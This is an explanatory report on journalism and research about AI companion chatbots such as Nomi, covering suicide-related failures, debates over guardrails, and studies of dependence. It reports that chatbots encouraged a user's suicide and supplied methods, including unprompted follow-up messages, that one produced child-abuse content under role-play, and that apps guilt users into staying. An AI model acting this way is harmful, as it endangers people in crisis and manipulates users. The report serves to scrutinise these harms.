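# MIT Technology Review's reporting on AI companion chatbots and user harms

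## What did MIT Technology Review report about the Nomi chatbot?

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting persona and memory that its maker offers as a friend, partner or confidant. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the app Nomi, the user sets the persona by choosing a name, a gender, a kind of relationship and a few character traits, and can add a backstory, according to *Nomi.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. For memory, the software stores what the user has written and later feeds parts of it back to the model. Nomi's maker trained its own model for companionship, and TechCrunch's *Nomi’s companion chatbots will now remember things* describes an extra step before each reply, in which the system selects memories relevant to the user's message. Some companions can also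 write to the user without a prompt, a feature called proactive messaging.

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for many tasks, and some people also use them for companionship. The technical difference between these chatbots and companion apps is shrinking. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, and The Decoder reported that Meta has had freelancers rate messages that its chatbots send first. Purpose distinguishes the two better. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for children, defines a companion in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) by its primary purpose of meeting the user's social needs. Duffy reported in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps* that companion apps also often have fewer guardrails, which are rules, filters or trained behaviours that keep a chatbot from producing harmful output.

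MIT Technology Review, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has covered AI companions in investigations, features and commentary. Its investigations include the Nomi story and one by James O'Donnell into a site that hosted sexually charged bots imitating underage celebrities. Its features have covered subjects such as users' grief over withdrawn models. In a commentary, *AI companions are the final stage of digital addiction*, O'Donnell (2025) argued that companions may be more addictive than social media. The magazine also publishes opinion pieces by outside contributors, including *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, in which Pataranutaporn and Mahari complained that lawmakers showed little interest in the harms of relationships with machines.

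### Two tests by one podcaster

The magazine published its investigation of Nomi on 6 February 2025. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) tells the story of Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota who pushes chatbots into absurd situations and performs the conversations on his show. He told Guo he does this partly to "mark off the dangerous spots." Nowatzki was not at risk of suicide and never meant to act on anything the chatbot produced.

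Nowatzki had been chatting for five months with a Nomi named "Erin". He had set it up as a romantic partner that liked deep conversation and sex, with interests including philosophy and Dungeons & Dragons. He led it into a love triangle, then told it that the other woman had shot Erin dead. The chatbot played along, replying that the conversation could not continue because Erin was dead. Nowatzki wrote that he could hear Erin's voice in the wind and told the chatbot to communicate from the afterlife.

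In late January 2025 he wrote that he wanted to be where Erin was, and the chatbot replied approvingly. When he spelled out that this would mean killing himself, it approved again and included instructions. When he pressed lightly for specifics, it listed means and compared their merits. When he wrote that he was losing his courage, it directly urged him to go through with it.

The most important moment is when Nowatzki explicitly told the chatbot that he intended to kill himself, and it continued the role-play. Until then, a reader could have dismissed the conversation as a ghost story on a role-play product. Nowatzki explained the behavior by calling Nomi a "yes-and" machine, after the rule in improvised theatre that performers accept whatever a partner offers. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user sycophancy, and this is an extreme case of it.

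But he had constructed it, and he knew that. So in early February he tried something closer to a control. He wanted to find out whether the ridiculous plot had caused the result, or perhaps the personality and interests he had picked for Erin. He started a new Nomi, "Crystal", left it on the default settings, and wrote about despair and suicidal thoughts. By his account the chatbot recommended methods within six prompts. (Guo puts "a few weeks" between the two tests, which her own dates hardly allow. Nothing else hangs on it.)

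He had also switched on proactive messaging, then a new feature, which Nomi's blog promoted as giving the chatbots more agency while the user is away. The next day he found two new messages. The morning message endorsed the plan he had talked about and urged him to carry it out. The later message praised his bravery and urged him not to have second thoughts.

These messages are arguably worse than anything in the Erin conversation, because the software brought the subject back twice without being prompted. A chat that goes wrong normally stops when the user closes the app, and a person in crisis may be in a different state of mind by the next morning. A simple rule might not have prevented this. According to The Decoder, the training materials for Meta's version of the feature keep unprompted messages off emotional topics unless the user has raised them first, as Nowatzki had.

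Guo also found that several users had reported conversations about suicide on Nomi's Discord server, dating back to at least 2023. One user wrote in November 2023 that a Nomi had enthusiastically supported the idea of a suicide pact. In that case, the chatbot backed down when the user pressed it, treated the idea as a joke and told the user not to go through with it. The user did not respond to Guo's request for comment.

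### What Glimpse AI answered

Glimpse AI, the small self-funded company that makes Nomi, responded separately to Nowatzki and to Guo, but retellings merge the two responses.

Nowatzki first posted his screenshots on the Discord server. A volunteer moderator took the post down because of its subject and suggested a support ticket. In the ticket, Nowatzki asked for a hard stop whenever suicide comes up, or at least a crisis referral to 988, the US crisis line, with each reply. A support specialist wrote back that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts" and that "we also care about the seriousness of suicide awareness." Nowatzki replied that the bots have no thoughts or feelings and that there is nothing wrong with censoring them. He received no further reply, and he lost access to the Discord chat for a week without explanation.

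Guo also sent questions to the company, and a representative who did not give a name replied by email. The representative wrote that suicide has no simple answers, and that blocking words or refusing every sensitive conversation has severe consequences of its own. The company's approach, according to the email, was to keep teaching the AI to listen and to care about the user, with "a core prosocial motivation." On Nowatzki, the representative said that malicious users can still try to get around Nomi's "natural prosocial instincts", and welcomed reports that help the company harden its defences. The representative did not reply when Guo asked what these instincts were, and the company did not comment on Crystal's messages or on the risks of proactive messaging.

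Guo asked Alex Cardinell, the chief executive, what the company had done about Nowatzki's conversation and earlier complaints, whether Nomi permits its chatbots to discuss suicide, and whether it has any other guardrails. Cardinell did not answer any of these questions. Without the answers, nobody outside the company can tell whether a filter failed or there was no filter.

The phrase in the magazine's headline, that the company did not want to "censor" the chatbot, comes from a support ticket. Guo wrote in November 2025 that the company had told her it would not "censor" the chatbot, but the February article attributes the words to the reply to Nowatzki. A support worker's sentence is weaker evidence of policy than a statement to the press. In the magazine's defense, the difference may not matter much, because the company's emailed statement also rejects the kind of hard stop Nowatzki had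 asked for, though in more careful language.

Cardinell had explained the thinking to TechCrunch some months earlier. He said that some people probably download Nomi at one of the lowest points of their lives, and that "the last thing I want to do is then reject those users." He wanted them to feel heard so that they would open up and reconsider. He also said users had told him of a Nomi that got them out of a situation in which they wanted to hurt themselves, or encouraged them to see a therapist. That is a reason not to end a conversation as soon as a user mentions self-harm, but not a reason for a chatbot to tell users how to hurt themselves.

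### How far the screenshots go

Guo relied mainly on Nowatzki's screenshots of the conversations and of his correspondence with the company. She showed screenshots to Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Clinic, who was struck by how explicit they were. Jain is also co-counsel in a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, the largest companion platform, so she is hardly neutral. But Guo reported no denial from Glimpse AI that the exchanges took place, and the company's representative seemed to assume they had when remarking on malicious users.

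Nowatzki was looking for a failure and found one in both of the chatbots he tried, but his tests do not show how often such failures happen. Nobody outside the company knows how many of Nomi's conversations about suicide fail this way. The Discord posts do not help much in estimating the number, because people post when something odd has happened, but they do make it unlikely that the problem began with Nowatzki.

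The company's explanation about malicious users fits Erin much better than Crystal. The role-play with Erin, which involved a murder, a ghost and a voice in the wind, is a plausible way to get around a chatbot's training. The conversation with Crystal involved default settings and a user who wrote that he was in despair, which the company should expect from some customers on an ordinary day. How well the explanation fits Crystal depends a lot on how hard Nowatzki steered in those six prompts, but a guardrail that worked reliably when a user says he wants to die and asks how, the plainest case, would have caught both conversations.

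Neither test is evidence that anyone came to harm, but Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT researcher who co-wrote the opinion piece on addictive intelligence, made a reasonable judgement about the risk. He told Guo that a person's psychological profile is a big predictor of whether such an interaction ends badly, and that for someone with depression, an exchange like Nowatzki's could be the nudge toward a bad outcome.

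Nomi is also small. Guo cited market data that put it at 120,000 downloads, compared with 51 million for Character.AI, though download counts exclude people who use Nomi only through a web browser. Nomi's users still spent an average of 41 minutes a day with its chatbots, less than the two hours or more that the celebrity-bot site O'Donnell covered claimed for its active users.

### A harsher test in Sydney

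One of those browser users was Raffaele Ciriello, who lectures in business information systems at the University of Sydney. A member of the public had emailed him extensive documentation of harmful output from Nomi, and he decided to test the chatbot himself. *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (Ciriello, 2025) described a single session of less than 90 minutes on the free plan, which allowed 50 messages a day. He passed the age check with a false birth date and a throwaway email address.

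Ciriello's set-up was far more provocative than Nowatzki's. He created a character aged 16 with a sexual role, turned on the role-playing and explicit modes, and posed as a 45-year-old man. The chatbot accepted a change of the character's age to eight, described abuse, and gave advice on how to abuse a child. When Ciriello feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him and gave detailed instructions. When he wrote that he wanted to take others with him, it supported that too and offered ideas. The session ended with racial slurs and calls for violence against minorities.

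Glimpse AI gave a longer reply than it had given Guo. It said that every major language model can be jailbroken, or talked past its guardrails, and that if someone had coerced Nomi into producing harmful content, that did not reflect its intended behaviour. The company had asked for evidence but not received it, and concluded that this was a bad-faith attempt to manipulate the model. The Conversation, which first published the piece, noted that it had sent a detailed summary but no full transcript, to protect the author's confidentiality and limit legal liability.

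Glimpse AI's defence is partly right. Ciriello built an abusive scenario and then escalated it, and without a transcript the company could not check how he got from one stage to the next. His session is weaker evidence of what an ordinary lonely user will see than Crystal's six prompts are. But the defence is weak on the sexual role-play with a minor, because Ciriello put the age in the character's description at the start and did not have to trick the app.

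He also quoted Nomi's public commitment to AI that remains "unfiltered and uncensored". This suggests that the support specialist's sentence to Nowatzki was more than one employee's clumsy wording.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), published on 30 April, covered a broader set of tests on the companion apps Nomi, Character.AI and Replika, conducted with help from Brainstorm, a mental-health lab at Stanford's medical school. The testers looked for harms that earlier research had documented in relationships between people and chatbots: sexual misconduct and aggression, manipulation, misinformation, abuse and stereotypes, drug use, self-harm and suicide. They posed as teenagers for much of the testing. The companies declined to supply information about their models and did not see the findings before publication, according to Creative Collaboration's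 *AI companions aren’t safe for anyone under 18, states blockbuster report* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article.

The organisation rated companions an "Unacceptable" risk to anyone under 18. Its chief executive, Steyer (2025), wrote in *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends* that all the platforms gave in to users' wishes regardless of the harm and failed to recognise users in crisis. Testers easily got past Nomi's age gate, which relied on whatever birth date the user typed in.

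Common Sense Media's findings support Guo's reporting in a general way, since they include suggestions of self-harm and come from a larger effort than one podcaster's. But they pool three apps, and the examples that drew most attention came from the two other than Nomi. Character.AI produced a recipe for napalm and encouraged a tester who showed signs of mania and planned to go camping alone. The Nomi exchange that reporters picked up was about jealousy. A tester asked whether having a real boyfriend was unfaithful, and the chatbot answered that being with someone else would betray a promise of "forever". Common Sense Media was also campaigning at the time for bills in California and New York to restrict companions for minors. That doesn't cast doubt on the transcripts, but it may have influenced which ones the group chose.

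Cardinell, who had been silent in February, now talked to several outlets. He agreed that children should not use Nomi, called it an adults-only app, and backed stronger age checks as long as they preserve users' anonymity. Dupré printed his full statement in *Stanford Researchers Say No Kid Under 18 Should Be Using AI Chatbot*. In it, he wrote that multiple users credited Nomi with saving their lives. He also sent Dupré a screenshot of a Nomi talking with a user who showed signs of psychosis and claimed to have stopped taking medication. The chatbot's reply expressed worry, warned of the danger and urged the user to see a doctor.

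There is no reason to think the screenshot is fake. The company chose it, just as Nowatzki chose his, and both can be real because the same product can give a sensible reply to one user in crisis and a dreadful one to the next. Users could only know what to expect from a count of both kinds of reply. Glimpse AI has the conversations but offered testimonials instead.

Ciriello found Nomi rated for ages 12 and up on Google Play, while Apple's store lists it for adults only. When Robb presented Common Sense Media's ratings in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, some time after November 2025, the organization still saw no effective enforcement of age limits. Nowatzki was 46, so even the strictest age check would not have changed what Erin or Crystal produced. On misuse by adults, Cardinell told The Markup in *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025) that the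 company was continuously working to "harden Nomi's defenses", as its representative had told Guo in February.

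## What should a chatbot do when a user talks about suicide?

Glimpse AI's case against word blocks and blanket refusals is better than its handling of Nowatzki suggests, because a filter that reacts to words can miss what people in distress write. Character.AI argued in court that nobody had mentioned suicide in a 14-year-old's last conversation with its chatbot. Meetali Jain told Guo in response that people don't have to use the word to mean it. A word filter would also have missed Nowatzki's line about wanting to be where Erin was.

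Refusals can also harm users when they work as designed. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues) reviews clinical research indicating that asking people about suicide does not give them the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts. Treatments that address suicide directly have also worked better than those that avoid the subject.

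The fullest defense of Nomi is Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, a 2026 reply to a television segment by the comedian John Oliver. It argues that people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else because they fear judgment, losing their job or involuntary commitment. Cardinell had said on the podcast Hard Fork that Nomi prioritizes staying in character even on sensitive subjects, and that users mostly turn to AI when they have no human to talk to. If the chatbot suddenly broke character, the user might stop trusting it and ignore any help it then offered. Cardinell also said that Nomi refers users to crisis resources when they need them.

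Nowatzki's chatbots, Erin and Crystal, both failed to meet even Techdirt's minimum standard, which is that chatbots should avoid encouraging suicide or providing methods. But his preferred remedy, a hard stop at any mention of suicide, was too broad, and Glimpse AI had good reason to resist it.

### Censorship or guardrails

The support specialist conflated two arguments in refusing to "censor" the AI's language and thoughts. One is that the chatbot has thoughts of its own to protect, and the other is that adult customers want unfiltered talk.

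The idea that the chatbot has thoughts to protect is much weaker. Nowatzki rejected it in his reply to the ticket, and Jain told Guo that what Nomi calls censorship is just guardrails. In her view, describing AI as a sentient being that people can manage but never fully tame contradicts what is known about how developers program these models. Jonathan May, who works on empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, called it irresponsible to ascribe a self to a model. He thought Nomi's marketing, which promised a companion with "memory and a soul", went far beyond the industry norm. The company's own email also conflicts with the idea, since the company already shapes what its model writes by continuing to teach it to care about users.

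The argument about adult users deserves more respect. Guo reported that Nomi's fans prefer it to competitors partly because its conversations are unfiltered. FIRE, a US free-speech group, argued more generally that if lawsuits against OpenAI succeed, chatbot makers will have to treat capable adults as if they were on suicide watch. Plenty of adults enjoy grim fiction, and a guardrail that made a chatbot break off at every dark turn would make it useless to them.

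But those adults lose very little if a chatbot declines to list means of suicide for someone who has just said plainly that he intends to die, and in Crystal's case there was no fiction to protect. Companies also can't simply rely on what users say they want. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who works on suicide prevention, told Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, that a suicidal crisis narrows attention until suicide seems the only way out, and that the urge often weakens within days or hours. If someone wants unfiltered talk when calm, that is poor evidence of what they would want in a crisis. Whiteside also described scripts that suicidal people share online, which instruct a chatbot "therapist" never to refer them to professionals, and a company that follows every adult's instructions will follow these too.

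### Keeping the conversation going

A chatbot can also fail by responding coldly. In July 2025, Judd and colleagues, from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, which trains therapists, had 43 US clinicians and trainees play five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital, one per message. The participants put each message in their own words and then assessed whether the reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a hotline, and invited the user to keep talking.

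Nearly all of the 829 replies expressed empathy, but only 41% gave a specific resource and 14% invited more conversation. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes a model that offers kind words and then "closes the door". Invitations became rarer as the user made more disclosures. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% at the seventh turn, about a sixth of the chance at the first.

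That somewhat overstates the result. The chance that the model invited more talk about self-injury fell to a sixth of its starting level, but it started at only about 5%, the lowest for any disclosure. The model kept answering throughout, and the odds that it acknowledged the risk rose by 62% about every two turns. The researchers tested one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of disclosure, and they measured agreement with clinical guidelines, not effects on people at risk. Still, the result supports Glimpse AI's general point, because a reply can be polite and free of dangerous content and still leave a person feeling dismissed.

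When defenders of companion chatbots cite users' own accounts, they usually cite *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). The researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

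Those thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how often a companion helps. The survey included no students who didn't use Replika, so it can't show how similar students fared without it. Participants came from the app's list of users and had to have used it for a month, so the survey missed anyone who had quit early in distress. The 3% is also a share of all respondents, but the useful figure would be a share of those who had been suicidal.

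404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* raised further objections. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, before major changes to how Replika talked to users. Some users have posted screenshots of Replikas encouraging suicide, and the company has used the study to promote the app. The accounts in the study may still be true, but they describe an older product. The screenshots don't show how often such replies occur.

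Replika's design at the time matters most for Nomi. According to Maples and colleagues, the app immediately referred users to crisis lines if they typed keywords about suicide, depression or abuse, and clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. The thirty students were therefore crediting a companion that had guardrails, including a keyword trigger.

Continuing the conversation also carries a risk, because the chatbot may become the only place where the person talks about their suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether she would otherwise have told one of them. Techdirt counts ease of disclosure as a benefit, but it is one only if the conversation leads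 the person to help.

### Crisis referrals and liability

Adding a crisis referral is easy, and Pataranutaporn pointed out to Guo that search engines and social networks already do it. But Scienceline, a science magazine, reported on a test of 29 chatbots in which none responded adequately. Of these, 24 were meant for mental health care and five were general-purpose. The researchers graded each on whether and how it intervened, for instance by suggesting a hotline or insisting that the user get help at once, and rated 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, contrasts this result with the modest benefits in the Replika survey, and attributes good performance to clinical care in the design, not to the underlying technology.

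The biggest general-purpose chatbots now handle the most obvious cases better than they used to. Common Sense Media (2025) acknowledged this improvement in November after testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, but found that they still missed other mental-health conditions in young people.

Some critics think crisis hotline referrals can themselves do harm. Miers and Yeh, both at the University of Akron's law school, argued in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* (April 2026) that a hotline message at the first sign of distress can cause shame or frustration, especially in people who already know about the hotline and came for something else. Techdirt adds that some people distrust the 988 hotline because they fear discrimination or a visit from the police. Miers and Yeh expect matters to get worse if the law holds companies responsible for failing to prevent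 suicides. They argue that companies will push 988 whether or not the user mentioned suicide, or cut conversations off, and will invest less in detecting distress. Worldcrunch's *Chatbots and Suicide* likewise predicts more warnings and quicker shutdowns. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield instead.

The incentive is real, but there is little evidence of the effect so far. Techdirt concedes that new legislation does not seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models. The argument is also much stronger against liability for failing to prevent a suicide than against liability for encouraging one. A company liable only for encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it would have no reason to end a conversation with someone who was merely sad.

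Whiteside's proposal combines conversation with referral. The chatbot would first judge how urgent the situation is, because a person whose suicidal thoughts come and go needs a different reply from one who plans to act today. In an acute crisis, it would offer to connect the user to the 988 crisis line and suggest ways to lower stress during the call. It would refuse every request for suicide methods, since reducing access to them is among the most effective forms of prevention. It would also keep reminding the user that it is a machine.

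Whiteside and Cardinell disagree mainly about that reminder. Both want the chatbot to keep talking and to refer people to help when necessary, but Cardinell wants it to stay in character throughout the crisis. Techdirt says research supports him, but the research it describes concerns impersonal hotline messages, so it offers little support for having a chatbot continue to play a fictional girlfriend.

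### Alerting parents, friends or the police

In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be reasonable to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. He acknowledged that this would be a change. Earlier that month, Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) quoted OpenAI's policy, under which the company might report imminent threats to others but, to respect privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

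Techdirt warned that police involvement can make a suicidal crisis more dangerous, and doubted that OpenAI's staff could tell when that would happen. Whiteside and other suicide-prevention specialists have urged companies to avoid "carceral responses". The threat of a police visit also affects people who never receive one. Techdirt quoted an anonymous ChatGPT user who credited the chatbot with saving their life, partly because they could say they were suicidal without anyone calling the police.

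OpenAI has since put more effort into alerting people the user knows. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults in May. An adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept the role. If the software flags a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to take less than an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice that includes none of the chat. This avoids most of the objections to calling the police, but it only helps people who set it up beforehand.

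ChatGPT's alerts for parents did poorly in testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and by October Common Sense Media had run 450 prompts through it and counted two parental alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The seriousness of the result depends on how many of the prompts called for an alert. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reported that the product failed to alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide, and that Common Sense Media advises against anyone under 18 using it. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that families who never link their accounts get no alerts.

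### Hanging up

In October 2025, O'Donnell argued for a blunter measure, letting chatbots end conversations, in *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you*. He wrote that endless conversation can feed delusions and worsen crises, and that users easily get past the usual redirections. He cited the Raine lawsuit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son crisis resources but kept discussing suicide with him for hours a day.

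Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, warned O'Donnell that stopping a conversation can also be dangerous if the user has become dependent on the chatbot. She suggested that a cut-off might make sense when a model encourages someone to shun real relationships, or when delusional themes appear. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that experts had advised the company that continued dialogue might be better than cutting people off, and that ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks in long sessions. The measures OpenAI listed in May 2026 included refusing requests for methods, showing local crisis lines and suggesting breaks, but still did not include ending conversations.

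The study by Judd and colleagues gives OpenAI's answer some indirect support, since clinicians regard even a gentle withdrawal as a hazard. But O'Donnell wasn't proposing that chatbots end the conversation at the first mention of suicide. His idea is most persuasive when the chatbot has become the source of harm, as Erin had. Ending that chat would have been better than what Nowatzki got, though a firm refusal with an offer of help would have been better still. Ending the chat with Crystal would have achieved little unless it also turned off proactive messaging.

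Anthropic already lets some Claude models end conversations, but for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says the feature is for persistently abusive users and was developed mainly because the company is unsure whether its models have moral status. AI News' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* reports that the user can start a new conversation, and that Claude does not end chats that show signs of self-harm or crisis. Even a company that takes its model's possible welfare seriously therefore puts the user's safety first, so Nomi's talk of the AI's "thoughts" justifies very little.

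### Objections to the coverage

Techdirt's essay is mostly about Oliver, but it accuses the media more widely of sensational headlines, stigmatizing language and portraying users as ill. It also objects to coverage that dwells on suicide methods or reduces a suicide to a single cause. Guidance for reporters advises against such practices because they can add to stigma and prompt further suicides.

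Some of this applies to Guo's article. She wrote "commit suicide", a phrase that Techdirt traces to a time when people condemned suicide as a moral wrong. She also gave more detail than the story needed about the methods Erin listed, since readers could have understood the failure from the fact that the chatbot gave instructions. The headline is lurid, though accurate.

The complaint about single causes doesn't apply to Guo's article, because nobody died in Nowatzki's tests. When Guo mentioned the boy in the Character.AI case, she attributed the claim that Character.AI was responsible to the lawsuit and noted his earlier mental-health problems. She also wrote that many people have had good or harmless experiences with companions, and she included the 988 number. Techdirt's complaint that Oliver left out most of Cardinell's answer doesn't apply to Guo either, because Cardinell didn't give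 her an answer.

A fairer criticism is that she quoted a lawyer, a computer scientist and a researcher who studies chatbots' effects on mental health, but no one who spoke as a clinician treating suicidal patients. Someone like Whiteside could have told readers which part of Glimpse AI's reply had clinical support.

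## Do companion chatbots cause dependence or mental-health crises?

A bad reply about suicide endangers people already in crisis. In April 2025, O'Donnell argued that dependence could be a much more widespread risk, because the way developers train companions may make them hard to give up.

### "Addictive intelligence"

Pataranutaporn and Mahari had made a similar argument in August 2024. Social media depends on content that other people make, whereas a generative model can produce endless new material to suit a single user. They argued that the model has no preferences of its own and gives back whatever the user hopes to find. They cited their own research showing that people who see or want caring motives in an AI write to it in ways that bring out caring replies, and called the result an "echo chamber of affection". They suggested that, over time, users could lose some of their ability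 to deal with people who have desires of their own.

O'Donnell described how training could produce such a companion. Developers improve many models by rewarding them for reaching a goal. If the goal is to keep users talking or get them to disclose personal data, the model may learn to flatter them and discourage them from leaving.

The idea that companies train companions to maximise the time users spend or how much they disclose is conjecture. Neither article identified a company that had done this. O'Donnell wrote only that a model "might" get such instructions, and Pataranutaporn and Mahari wrote that they "expect" the incentives behind addictive internet platforms to shape companions too. But developers can end up with a flattering chatbot without such a goal. As Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI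 relationships*, developers typically train models to win people's approval in brief, isolated exchanges, where people respond well to warmth.

Chatbots' flattery is well documented. The Next Web (2026) described a Stanford study, published in *Science* that March, in which 11 leading models were 49% more sycophantic than humans and affirmed users even when they described unethical or harmful behaviour. In experiments with more than 2,400 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility.

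There is now also good evidence on how companion apps respond when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps, not including Nomi, by having GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies pressured the user to stay, for example through guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. It was zero on the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without pressuring them.

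The same team had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and varied its reply when they said goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain farewell and 98 seconds when the chatbot wrote that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the extra messages. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

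An extra minute and a half of use falls far short of dependence. The audit also can't show whether a company designed these replies or a model learned them from the romance and melodrama in its training text. In a further experiment, the manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that wanted to keep customers for years might have reason to train its model to avoid such farewells.

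### What the randomised trials found

Pataranutaporn helped test his own worry in a four-week trial with 981 adults, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the trial that March in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of conversation (anything the participant liked, a daily personal topic, or a daily impersonal one). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT and filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

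Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. This result fits the addiction argument better than any other in the trial, but it is only a correlation. The researchers did not assign how much time participants spent with ChatGPT, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more.

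The effects of random assignment were small and fit the argument rather poorly. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet they scored lower on dependence than text users once the researchers held time constant. That adjustment is questionable, because if an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, it removes some of that harm from the result. Personal conversations, the closest to companionship, left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent.

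Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month across all nine groups. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. More than 70% of participants had never used a companion app, so this was not a trial of companion users. Participants averaged about five minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 41 for users of Nomi.

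Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, came closer to testing the mechanism. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activations to turn one trait up or down. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. They made five versions of one open model, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

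At first, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to four. Attachment increased, however. People with a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about six points on average, and the sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, and 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The study's researchers estimated that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional rather than political.

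This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the models that produced the most attachment.

Evidence of harm is much weaker. Warm models slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks, and the models made no detectable difference to emotional or social health after a month. People assigned to emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 of a standard deviation). Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit rather than damage, because the emotional group did about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once. The study covered a month of short weekday chats in a general population under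 close monitoring, so it is weak evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion.

### Confiding in Character.AI

Most of the evidence on people like that comes from surveys. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as friend, companion or partner.

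Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being, but using the app mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being. This link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the app intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app for companionship.

Stanford University (2026) announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The study can't show that opening up was the cause, because Zhang and colleagues asked about chatbot use and well-being in the same survey. People may confide in a chatbot because they are already unhappy, and the finding about small social networks suggests that this explains at least some of the association.

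*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's follow-up about a year later, which 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered. Those who had used the app most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it, roughly as Pataranutaporn and Mahari predicted. Earlier use had only a weak, indirect link to later well-being. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, heavy users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others felt worse.

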